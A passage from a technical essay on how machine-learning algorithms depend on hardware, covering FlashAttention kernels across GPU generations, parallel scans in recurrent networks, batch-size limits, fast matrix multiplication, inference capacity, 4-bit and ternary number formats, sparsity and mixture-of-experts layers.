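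In one test with GPT-2 on an A100, Dao and colleagues' method performed more operations than standard attention (75.2 billion versus 66.6 billion) because it recalculates the attention scores during the backward pass instead of storing them. But it moved only 4.4 GB of data, compared with 40.3 GB, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) reports a speedup of up to 7.6 times for GPT-2, while *Not All Attention Is Equal* reports a typical speedup of two to three times over standard PyTorch versions.

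Making exact attention several times as fast on the same chips also changed which learning algorithms were worth using. Researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention that skip some of the arithmetic, usually with some loss of quality. These approximations now had to compete with a much faster exact method, and skipping arithmetic was not enough if data traffic stayed high.

### A new kernel for each generation of chip

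FlashAttention's advantage did not carry over fully to later chips. Dao's second version, from 2023, divided the work better and reached 50% to 73% of the A100's peak speed. On the next chip, the H100, the same version reached only 35%. A third version in 2024 raised this to 75% by letting data transfers, matrix multiplications and softmax overlap. The fourth, from 2026, targets the Blackwell generation and reaches about 71% of the B200's peak.

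The fourth version was necessary because the parts of the chip had improved at different rates. Each of the B200's processor blocks can perform 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as the H100's, but on both chips a processor block can compute only 16 exponentials per cycle. A block of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128 requires 8.4 million matrix operations and 16,384 exponentials. On the H100, the matrix operations take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials 1,024, so the exponentials can be computed while the matrix operations run. On the B200, both take 1,024 cycles, so doubling the speed of the matrix units again would not make this computation any faster.

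*The Hitchhiker's Guide* explains that the bottleneck had moved to the exponential units and the fast memory on the processor. HBM was not the cause this time, since its bandwidth rose from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to 8 on the B200, a slightly larger proportional gain than that of the matrix units.

FlashAttention-4 computes some exponentials with a polynomial, which needs only multiplications and additions. It also divides work among groups of threads. According to *AVO* (2026), some groups load data, others compute the softmax, and others correct the running output when the maximum score changes. The kernel subtracts the maximum from the scores to prevent overflow, but the final division cancels whatever number is subtracted, so the kernel can skip many of these corrections.

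Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) take this further in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. For attention in which every token sees every other, they subtract a fixed number in the softmax and never correct the running output. Their kernel was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases, though part of the gain comes from a faster approximation of the exponential. It was 1.5% slower in the forward pass of causal attention, the kind language models use, where each token sees only earlier ones. Even so, the corrections had become worth removing by 2026, although in 2022 they took little time compared with the memory traffic they saved.

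Translating an old kernel into a new chip's instructions is not enough. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) simulated a translated FlashAttention-3 on the B200, a Blackwell chip, and FlashAttention-4 was still faster because Blackwell runs better with larger blocks and more independent stages. The evidence is limited, since no B200 was available and the simulation could only be compared roughly with published speeds. Chips of the same generation can also need different kernel designs. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels written for NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell cards can't fully use the data-centre version, which has a separate on-chip memory for the results of matrix multiplication.

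The attention formula remained the same through all four versions, and a researcher could keep training the same network. The coupling between hardware and algorithm is in the kernel, so most users experience it as a software update. But someone has to write that update, and an architecture with few users may never get one.

### Recurrent networks and parallel scans

Other delays come from the order of the calculation. A traditional recurrent network updates its hidden state h with a formula such as

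h_t = tanh(W·h_(t−1) + U·x_t)

where x_t is the current token and W and U are tables of weights. The network can compute U·x_t for all tokens at once, but W·h_(t−1) has to wait for the previous state. If each step takes at least 5 microseconds, a text of 4,096 tokens takes 20 milliseconds per layer, no matter how many arithmetic units the chip has. Training on many texts together keeps more units busy but doesn't shorten the wait.

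During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a text in parallel, because the whole text is already known and a mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to thousands of positions in a large matrix multiplication, so it does many calculations for each byte it reads from memory.

Transformers lose this advantage when generating text, because each new token depends on the last and they too must produce tokens in order. They must also read the stored keys and values of every earlier token. In a 7-billion-weight model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the stored keys and values grow by about half a megabyte per token, and after some 27,000 tokens they would take up as much memory as the weights. A recurrent network's state stays the same size regardless of the text's length. The same chip can therefore suit transformers better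 for training and recurrent networks better for generating long outputs.

Newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba (Albert Gu and Tri Dao, 2023), recover much of the lost parallelism by leaving the nonlinear function out of the update:

h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + b_t

Here a_t and b_t may depend on the current token but not on the previous state. Two consecutive steps then combine into one step of the same form:

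(a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) = (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

Suppose each step multiplies the state by a and adds b. Every a is ½, the values of b are 8, 4, 2 and 6, and the state starts at 0. Working in order gives states of 8, 8, 6 and 9. Alternatively, one processor can combine the first two steps into a single step with (a, b) = (¼, 8) while another combines the last two into (¼, 7). Combining these gives (1/16, 9), which produces the same final state of 9 in two rounds instead of four. This method is called a parallel scan. A full scan also recovers the states in between, and for 4,096 tokens it needs about 12 to 24 rounds, depending on the version. It performs more operations than the step-by-step method, but far fewer of them must run one after another.

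The trick doesn't work directly with tanh, because two nonlinear steps don't combine into one of the same form. It also takes a lot of computation if a_t is a full matrix, because combining steps then means multiplying matrices. Mamba therefore gives each number in the state its own multiplier. It also keeps the states in fast on-chip memory, much as FlashAttention does with scores. Mamba2, from 2024, restricts the multipliers further so that most of the computation is matrix multiplication, and its core layer runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's.

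These restrictions can limit what a network learns. In *ParaRNN*, for example, Mamba2 failed the parity task, which is to determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The scan itself doesn't rule out parity, because a linear update can solve it by setting a_t to −1 for each one and to 1 for each zero. But Mamba only allows multipliers between 0 and 1. Deciding how much of a recurrent network's weakness comes from the hardware therefore means checking which restrictions the hardware requires.

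### Limits on adding more chips

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a program. If that part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A program that can spread 95% of its work across processors runs only 19.6 times as fast on 1,000 processors as on one, and adding more can never make it more than 20 times as fast.

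The law also applies when only one kind of arithmetic unit gets faster. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 80 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond training step. Matrix units ten times as fast shorten the step to 28 milliseconds, a speedup of 3.6. If better kernels first reduce the other 20 milliseconds to 10, the same units shorten the step from 90 milliseconds to 18, a speedup of 5. The software improvement raises the gain from the new hardware, so the two are coupled in the sense defined earlier.

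Training also has a chain of its own, because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. A laboratory can use more chips by processing more examples per step (a larger batch), which gives a more accurate average gradient. Once the average is accurate enough, additional examples barely change it. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a simple approximation for this in 2018:

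steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

B is the batch size, S_min is the number of steps needed with an extremely large batch, and B_crit is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. The table shows an invented example in which S_min is 10,000 steps, B_crit is a million tokens, and the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch size.

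| Tokens per step | Relative number of chips | Steps | Total tokens | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion | 1 |
| 1 million | 4 | 20,000 | 20 billion | 2.5 |
| 4 million | 16 | 12,500 | 50 billion | 4 |
| 16 million | 64 | 10,625 | 170 billion | 4.7 |

Going from 16 chips to 64 increases the total arithmetic more than threefold but shortens training by only 15%. A faster chip would help more than additional ones, because it shortens every step without needing a larger batch. However, the critical batch size tends to rise during training, and optimizers that adjust for the shape of the loss surface can often use larger batches. A laboratory with many chips may therefore prefer a different optimizer from one with few, even if the chips are identical.

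### A cheaper way to multiply matrices

Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, so a method that needs far fewer operations might seem very useful. The ordinary method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October 2026 and released a proof on November 24 that no method can do better. OpenAI says it has formalized the result for the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version of the October method.

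OpenAI's November paper also gives a lower bound for each matrix size, which the Lean version does not cover. The bound is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, or about 320 million for n = 8,192, compared with 550 billion for the ordinary method. Reducing the count 1,700-fold to reach this bound would make the multiplication at most about ten times as fast on a B200, because just moving the three matrices takes 0.05 milliseconds and the ordinary multiplication takes 0.49.

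Strassen's method shows how even a modest reduction in operations can backfire. It splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight, but also 18 additions of blocks, which have very low arithmetic intensity. For n = 8,192 on a B200, the saved multiplication is worth 0.06 milliseconds. If every addition reads its inputs from HBM and writes its result back, the additions cost 0.23. By the same calculation, one round of Strassen's method pays off only when

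n > 108 × (peak arithmetic speed / memory bandwidth)

or about 30,000 on the B200. On the imaginary chip with a tenth of the arithmetic speed, the threshold would be about 3,000. Kernels that merge the additions with the multiplications can lower both figures, but the direction is clear: the faster a chip's arithmetic is relative to its memory, the less it gains from methods that save arithmetic.

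Maier concludes that the new result would not change practical computing, because it concerns how operation counts grow with size, not running times. The exponent does not determine the constant factor in front of n^(9/4), which can be large enough to cancel the reduction in operations at any size a computer could store. If someone found a version with a small constant, it would perform so few operations per byte that memory bandwidth would limit it on any current accelerator. Benefiting fully from the algorithm would therefore require a different chip, with much more bandwidth and fewer matrix units.

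### Why capacity for AI agents grew faster than compute

Data movement also affects estimates of how fast hardware is improving. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. These estimates imply that the average unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

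The estimate uses an index, introduced by Li in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Most of the additional growth comes from newer chips, which have also improved in memory and communication. Agents benefit because they work in many turns and keep adding to a long context. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark of coding agents with contexts of over a million tokens, in which the system can reuse more than 95% of the stored keys and values. Reusing them saves arithmetic, but the chips still have to store, move and read them.

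Comparing NVIDIA's H100 and H200 isolates the effect of memory, because both use the same processor and perform the same number of FLOP per second. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times as many tokens from a model of 70 billion weights. Its bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so faster reading can't explain the whole gain. Its larger memory probably explains much of the rest. At one byte per weight, the model leaves 10 GB free on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. The extra space lets the H200 serve many more users at once, which raises the arithmetic intensity.

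Connections between chips can matter even more. Wing cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which the same B200 chip was 4.4 times as fast in a rack that links 72 GPUs. Spreading a language model across more chips lets them read its weights faster, but they also have to exchange results for every token, so memory bandwidth alone doesn't determine speed. Erdil (2025) models this tradeoff in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. In its summary of the findings, Epoch AI calls network latency a critical bottleneck and reports that generation speed rises with only the cube root of memory bandwidth. Eight times the bandwidth would then double the speed, whereas the simple roofline predicts eight times the speed for a single chip.

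Manufacturers report even larger ratios. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the company's new Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as its predecessor, the GB300. These are the seller's own best results, and they combine the effects of chips, connections and software. Software alone can have a large effect. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimization agent tripled a DeepSeek model's peak throughput on B200s compared with the serving program vLLM. This put the older chip ahead of comparable published results for the newer GB300, although similar tuning might well restore the GB300's lead.

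A growth rate near Li's 4.6 is suitable for forecasting how many agents the world can run, while a rate closer to Li's 2.6 is better for forecasting large training runs, which consist mostly of big matrix multiplications. A single hardware score works for both only if every part of the machine improves at the same rate. The score for agents also depends on today's algorithms. If researchers found a form of attention that needed a tenth of the stored keys and values, extra memory and bandwidth would help less, and the measured progress of the same chips over the same year would change.

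## Number formats and sparse networks

A chip can also save time by using shorter numbers or by skipping part of the arithmetic. Either can make the network perform worse, and the chip needs suitable circuits to get the full benefit.

### Range and precision

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, and the rest hold the fraction. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give smaller steps between neighbouring numbers.

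| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Smallest positive number | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.0000001 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1.0078 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.00098 |
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 1.125 |
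| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Apart from the sign, the 4-bit format can express only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Shorter numbers need less memory and bandwidth, and their multipliers need fewer transistors, so more multipliers fit on a chip. According to NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), its Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers four or six times as fast, depending on the chip version.

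Rounding can stop a network from learning. Suppose a gradient is 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the chip stores it in FP16. The nearest numbers FP16 can represent are 0 and about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and 0 is closer, so the gradient becomes 0 and the weight doesn't change. If most gradients in a layer are this small, the layer barely learns.

### Remedies for rounding errors

Loss scaling fixes this example. The program multiplies the loss by a constant, say 1,024, before the backward pass. By the chain rule, every gradient grows by the same factor. The gradient above becomes 2.05 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can store to within about 0.1%, and the optimizer then divides it by 1,024 in 32-bit arithmetic. Too large a constant would push the biggest gradients past 65,504, so programs usually raise the constant gradually, and when a gradient overflows, they skip the step and lower the constant. Bfloat16 has nearly the same range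 as FP32, so training in it rarely needs loss scaling, and the technique became mostly unnecessary once chips supported the format.

A gradient that is nonzero after the backward pass can also be lost to rounding when the weight is updated. In bfloat16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again, so a thousand such updates leave the weight at 1 instead of 2. The optimizer therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, adds the updates to that copy, and rounds it only for the multiplications. Boureille's program for the PDP-11 did the same. This copy limits how much memory low-precision training saves. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that 8-bit training leaves the memory for weights and optimizer data about the same.

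Four-bit numbers need a scale factor for each small block of values. For example, a block might contain 0.012, 0.003, −0.006 and 0.0007. Dividing by 0.002 makes the largest value 6, the maximum of the format, and gives 6, 1.5, −3 and 0.35. Only 0.35 has to be rounded, to 0.5. Multiplying by 0.002 then gives 0.012, 0.003, −0.006 and 0.001. If the block also contained 0.12, the scale would have to be 0.02, and the four values would come back as 0.01, 0, −0.01 and 0. Using small blocks limits how many values lose precision because of one outlier.

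The two main 4-bit formats differ in their scales. In MXFP4, 32 values share a scale that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, 16 values share a finer 8-bit scale, and the whole table shares a second, 32-bit scale. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

A Hadamard transform can also spread out outliers before rounding. This fixed pattern of additions and subtractions turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying it to both lists in a sum of products reduces the number of extreme values to round without changing the exact result.

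Rounding to the nearest number has another problem, which is that small values always lose. A gradient that is 0.1 after scaling becomes 0 every time. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring numbers at random, with

probability of rounding up = (z − lower) / (upper − lower)

For z = 0.1, which lies between 0 and 0.5, the chance of rounding up to 0.5 is 20%. The average result is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so over many steps the weight moves by about the right amount. Each result is noisier than with ordinary rounding, so NVIDIA's recipe uses stochastic rounding for gradients and ordinary rounding for weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers).

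### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Eight-bit training is now common. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, used it with a separate scale for each block of numbers, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists other large models that have done so since. The recommended recipe depends on the chip. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, multiplies 8-bit numbers but can't apply a separate scale to each block of 32 within the multiplication, so software has to do it. DeepSeek has asked chip makers for built-in support. The matrix units in NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation apply the scales in hardware.

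*Puro-2B* (2026) reports that 8-bit training made a network of 1.7 billion weights train 1.36 times as fast on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card, or 1.34 times after adjusting for quality. The faster operations made up 72% of the computation. If they had also taken 72% of the time, doubling their speed would have made training 1.56 times as fast.

Four-bit training is newer and harder to get right. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe combines stochastic rounding, Hadamard transforms and block scales that give the forward and backward passes the same rounded weights. It also leaves about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, in higher precision. Removing any of these made a 12-billion-weight network train worse. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) improved the rounding further. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model in the table, which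 uses a tenth of its weights for each token.

| Source | Weights | Tokens | Loss compared with higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Just over 1.5% worse than 8-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Less than 1.2% worse than 16-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 32 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | Less than 0.81% worse than 16-bit |
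| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 20 trillion | Less than 0.4% worse than 16-bit on average |

To get the last figure, NVIDIA switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. It didn't do a full 16-bit run, which would have been very expensive. Training became unstable at a later stage, but switching to 16 bits didn't help, so 4-bit rounding was probably not the cause.

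The 12-billion-weight model scored almost the same as its 8-bit counterpart (62.58% against 62.62%) on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but was about three points worse at coding. A smaller loss gap would be reassuring, because rounding still removes small gradients. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero weight gradients as 16-bit training in a smaller model.

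Short experiments can miss training failures. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model, with every layer in 4 bits, diverged only after 300 billion tokens. Their ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker recipes often looked better at first. But some architectures may not need higher-precision layers. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model that trained for about 4.5 trillion tokens without keeping its first or last layers in higher precision, then finished in 16 bits. The model is a "normalized" transformer, which keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length, and this may limit outliers.

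### How much of the speedup remains

The large NVIDIA runs show that 4-bit training can be stable, but not how much time it saves. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) measured both speed and loss for an 8-billion-weight network. The network was trained with each recipe for up to 160 billion tokens, and all the speed tests used the same type of chip.

| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup | Final loss compared with 16-bit |
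|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 18,800 | 1 | – |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's library | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% worse |
| The same, with the last four blocks in 16 bits | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% worse |
| MXFP4, Hu's own kernels | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% worse |

Even the best result is only half the fourfold speedup that Blackwell's matrix units offer, because much of the network still runs in higher precision and the chip has to find each block's scale, pack the numbers and arrange them differently for the forward and backward passes. Hu merged these steps into the neighbouring operations to reduce memory traffic, which explains much of the advantage over NVIDIA's library.

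Closing a 1% gap in loss would take about 37% more compute, assuming the exponent of 0.063 that Lu used as an illustration and a floor at half the current loss. Under the same assumptions, NVIDIA's library with every block in 4 bits would gain nothing, since it is 47% faster but would need 52% more compute. Keeping the last four blocks in 16 bits would leave a gain of about 10%, and using Hu's kernels would leave about 3%. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed floor, and each recipe had only one long run. Benchmark scores also ranked the recipes differently from the training loss.

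Finishing training in higher precision can close part of the gap but gives up some of the speedup. The *Dory1.0-4B* model trained about 20% faster in 4 bits than in 16, but it used 16 bits for the last quarter of its 6 trillion tokens, so the whole run would have been about 14% faster than one entirely in 16 bits.

As in Byrnes's low-bit example, the gain requires both a chip with 4-bit units and a stable training method. An H100 has no 4-bit matrix units, so a 4-bit recipe would only add rounding errors there, and Blackwell's fast 4-bit units do not help if training diverges. The 16-bit recipe can therefore be better on an H100 and the 4-bit recipe better on Blackwell. Researchers can still study 4-bit errors on older hardware by rounding numbers to 4-bit values and doing the arithmetic in 16 bits. They can find a stable method this way before the chip exists, but the method cannot speed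 up training until the chip is available.

### Scaling laws for precision

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues proposed a scaling law that treats low precision as a loss of weights. In simplified form,

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a constant fitted to experiments. If γ were 2.5, a billion 8-bit weights would be worth 960 million full-precision ones, and a billion 4-bit weights would be worth 800 million.

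*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that this law predicted floating-point training poorly, with large errors at low precision, and proposed a law that counts exponent bits, fraction bits and block size separately. The new law predicts that beyond a certain amount of data, more training makes a low-precision network worse. Larger networks, more bits and smaller blocks raise this limit.

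NVIDIA's 550-billion-weight model showed no sign of reaching such a limit. Its loss gap, measured just after each switch to 16 bits, was 0.27% at 5 trillion tokens, 0.28% at 10 trillion and 0.25% at 16 trillion. These results are compatible with the 2025 law, since the model is very large and some of its layers use higher precision.

A more basic problem is that the number of bits doesn't determine the penalty. *Quartet* (2025) found that different training methods at the same precision follow different scaling laws. By its estimates, 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A better rounding method can therefore make any rule about the optimal number of bits outdated, even if the chip stays the same. There is little theory to help, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls current understanding "predominantly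 empirical".

### Why random zeros may not save time

Pruning sets the least important weights of a network to zero. If 90% of the weights are zero, a matrix multiplication needs only a tenth of the arithmetic, but it may take just as long on a GPU.

A GPU's matrix unit works on whole tiles and multiplies the zeros along with everything else. It could skip a tile of all zeros, but there are almost none. If 90% of the weights are zero at random positions, the chance that all 256 weights in a 16 by 16 tile are zero is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about 2 in a trillion.

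The program could instead store only the nonzero weights and their positions. With 16 bits for each weight and 16 for its position, this takes a fifth of the original memory, even though only a tenth of the weights remain. The program must then fetch scattered inputs and use the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. On an H100, these perform about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while the matrix units perform 990 trillion 16-bit ones. Doing a tenth of the work at a fifteenth of the speed takes one and a half times as long. Pruning can still help when memory traffic limits speed, as in generating text for one user.

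Language models usually tolerate less pruning than this. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at about 50% random zeros, no earlier GPU kernel beat ordinary dense multiplication. Its own kernel does, partly by rearranging the weights so they can use circuits designed for a regular pattern of zeros. CPUs handle irregular zeros more easily. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) measured a speedup of about four times for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model with 90% zeros, using a CPU program written for sparse networks. Cerebras makes specialized chips that can skip zeros at any position.

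### Two weights out of four

Since 2020, NVIDIA's GPUs have supported a more regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which each group of four consecutive weights has at least two zeros. If the weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.7, pruning keeps 0.9 and −0.7 and records their positions, first and fourth. The matrix unit uses those positions to pick the matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same amount of work, so no part of the unit has to wait for another, and the theoretical speedup is a factor of 2.

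In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) timed 2:4 sparsity on three NVIDIA GPUs. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) tested it on an AMD chip, and *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) used it in training.

| Test of 2:4 sparsity | Speedup over dense |
|---|---|
| 8-bit multiplications, NVIDIA L40S | 1.65 |
| 8-bit multiplications, NVIDIA H100 | 1.42 |
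| 8-bit multiplications, NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 1.33 |
| Whole 8-billion-weight model reading prompts, H100 | 1.27 |
| 16-bit multiplications, AMD MI300A | 1.06 |
| Multiplications used in training | About 1.5 |
| Whole training step, 405 billion weights (estimate) | 1.2 |

*SpenseGPT* (2026) found that the speedup from pruning on a B200 GPU approached 2x only for large matrices, and that pruning sometimes made small ones run slower.

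Pruning also lowers accuracy. In Qin's tests, pruning an 8-bit model without retraining lowered its score on school maths problems from 55% to 3%. A version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens scored 63%, which was not significantly different from the dense model's score. Qin's own version, retrained on 1 billion tokens, had almost the same perplexity as the other retrained version but scored only 31%, so a pruned model can have good perplexity without having recovered its accuracy.

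Shorter numbers are usually a better way to get a twofold speedup than sparsity. On the H100, 2:4 sparsity with 16-bit numbers was only 74% as fast as dense 8-bit arithmetic, and its errors were at least five times as large. Qin explains that dropping the two smallest of every four normally distributed weights causes a relative error of about 36%, however precisely the chip stores the others, while rounding all of them to 8 bits causes an error of 0.6%. Sparsity is therefore mainly useful when a chip supports no shorter format. In 2026 the serving program vLLM removed support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it.

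The pattern also ties a trained network to particular chips. For 4-bit numbers, Blackwell requires the remaining weights to come in adjacent pairs, with two of every four pairs kept. Converting the network retrained for the older pattern discards a third of its remaining weights, and Qin found that this destroyed its accuracy. Removing fewer weights may preserve more accuracy. *SlideSparse* (2026) keeps six of every eight weights and rearranges them to run on the 2:4 circuits. It made one 7-billion-weight model 1.33 times as fast, the largest speedup possible from skipping a quarter of the multiplications.

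### Skipping whole blocks with mixture-of-experts layers

Mixture-of-experts layers skip far more arithmetic and need no special circuits for sparsity. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward layer, which consists of large matrix multiplications. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a score for the current token. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

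y = g₁E₁(x) + … + g_kE_k(x)

where E₁ to E_k are the chosen experts and g₁ to g_k are weights derived from their scores. The router learns along with the rest of the network. Training recipes usually also include some way of spreading tokens across the experts, since otherwise a few popular ones may do most of the work.

The model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has 512 experts per layer and runs 22 of them for each token, along with a shared one. It uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights per token. Like the pruned network, it skips 90% of its weights, but it skips entire matrices. The chip collects all the tokens that need the same expert and processes them in one dense multiplication.

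How much time this saves depends on the number of tokens. If the router spreads 8,192 tokens evenly, each expert gets 352, which is just enough to keep a B200's arithmetic units busy, given the roofline threshold of 281 operations per byte. With 100 users who each need one token, each expert gets about four. Together these users need nearly 99% of the experts, so the chip must read almost all the weights even though each token uses only a tenth of them. The layer therefore reduces arithmetic much more reliably than memory traffic. It also needs enough memory to hold every expert, and when the experts are on different chips, the chips must send tokens to each other.

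Utilization counts only the operations that each token needs, so it gives a rough idea of how much of a sparse network's saving in arithmetic becomes faster training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 34% on Huawei's chips, while PaLM, a dense model, reached 46% on Google's. If the difference came entirely from the experts, a tenfold saving in arithmetic would still make training about seven times as fast per token. The chips differ too much for this to be a measurement, but it suggests a much larger saving than 2:4 sparsity has delivered. The estimate doesn't cover how much quality the extra weights add, which changes with scale.

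### Networks with three weight values

A ternary network uses almost the lowest possible precision. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and needs at least log₂3 (about 1.58) bits. Multiplying an input by such a weight means adding the input, subtracting it or ignoring it, so the chip needs no multipliers for layers with ternary weights.

BitNet, a family of ternary language models from Microsoft, divides each group of weights by their average size and rounds each result to −1, 0 or 1. The weights 0.8, −0.1, −0.6 and 0.5 have an average size of 0.5 and become 1, 0, −1 and 1. For inputs of 5, 3, 2 and 4, the ternary sum is 5 − 2 + 4 = 7, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 3.5, compared with 4.5 for the original weights. The error is large, but the network adapts to the rounding because it is applied during training. Training still updates a high-precision copy of the weights, so ternary weights mainly save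 time and energy when running the finished network.

The early results were encouraging. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), a BitNet with 3 billion weights had slightly lower perplexity than a comparable full-precision model (9.91 against 10.04) and ran 2.7 times as fast. In *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version with 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2 on a range of tests, against 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and its weights took up 0.4 GB instead of 2.6 GB. It scored seven points lower than Qwen on MMLU, a test of knowledge. But Qwen was trained on different data, totaling 18 trillion tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ternary weights.

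Larger ternary models now exist. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes one that stores 27 billion weights in 5.9 GB instead of 54 GB. According to the company's website, its successor, Bonsai 2, retains 98.2% of the full-precision original's performance. That figure comes from the seller and is weak evidence of whether ternary weights would work as well in a frontier-size model.

Existing chips provide part of the benefit, because shorter weights take less time to read on any machine, which speeds up text generation for a single user. Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, found that up to 51.5% of the weights in 29 ternary models were zero. A storage format that uses this fact needs as little as 1.485 bits per weight, and it made text generation on Intel GPUs up to 1.27 times as fast as with earlier ternary kernels. But GPUs lack native ternary arithmetic,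 as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so a ternary network may gain very little when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it is with many users or long prompts.

A chip without multipliers could be much smaller. *TernScope* (2026) describes an array of ternary arithmetic units that takes up 88% less area than an 8-bit array with the same number of units, although this figure comes from design software, not a finished chip.

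Small ternary chips exist, at least as research projects. Kim, Lee and Yoo presented one called Slim-Llama in 2025 at ISSCC, a conference where teams usually show working silicon. *VitaLLM* (Lin and Chang, 2026) lists it at 20 square millimetres and 82 milliwatts, for models of up to 3 billion weights. Lin and Chang's own design occupies only 0.2 square millimetres, and they report that it generates 72 tokens per second from a 3-billion-weight BitNet on 59 milliwatts. They call it a silicon prototype but also describe a circuit design "targeting" a manufacturing process, so it isn't clear that anyone has made the chip. The power figure also seems incomplete, because reading 0.75 GB of weights from outside memory 72 times a second would probably take more than a watt by itself.

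Other proposals use reprogrammable chips or simulations. *TENET* (2025), which compared its design with other accelerators in simulation, attributes most of its 1.5-fold speedup to better memory access. These designs all run already trained models, mostly on small devices, and none is a substitute for a data-centre GPU.

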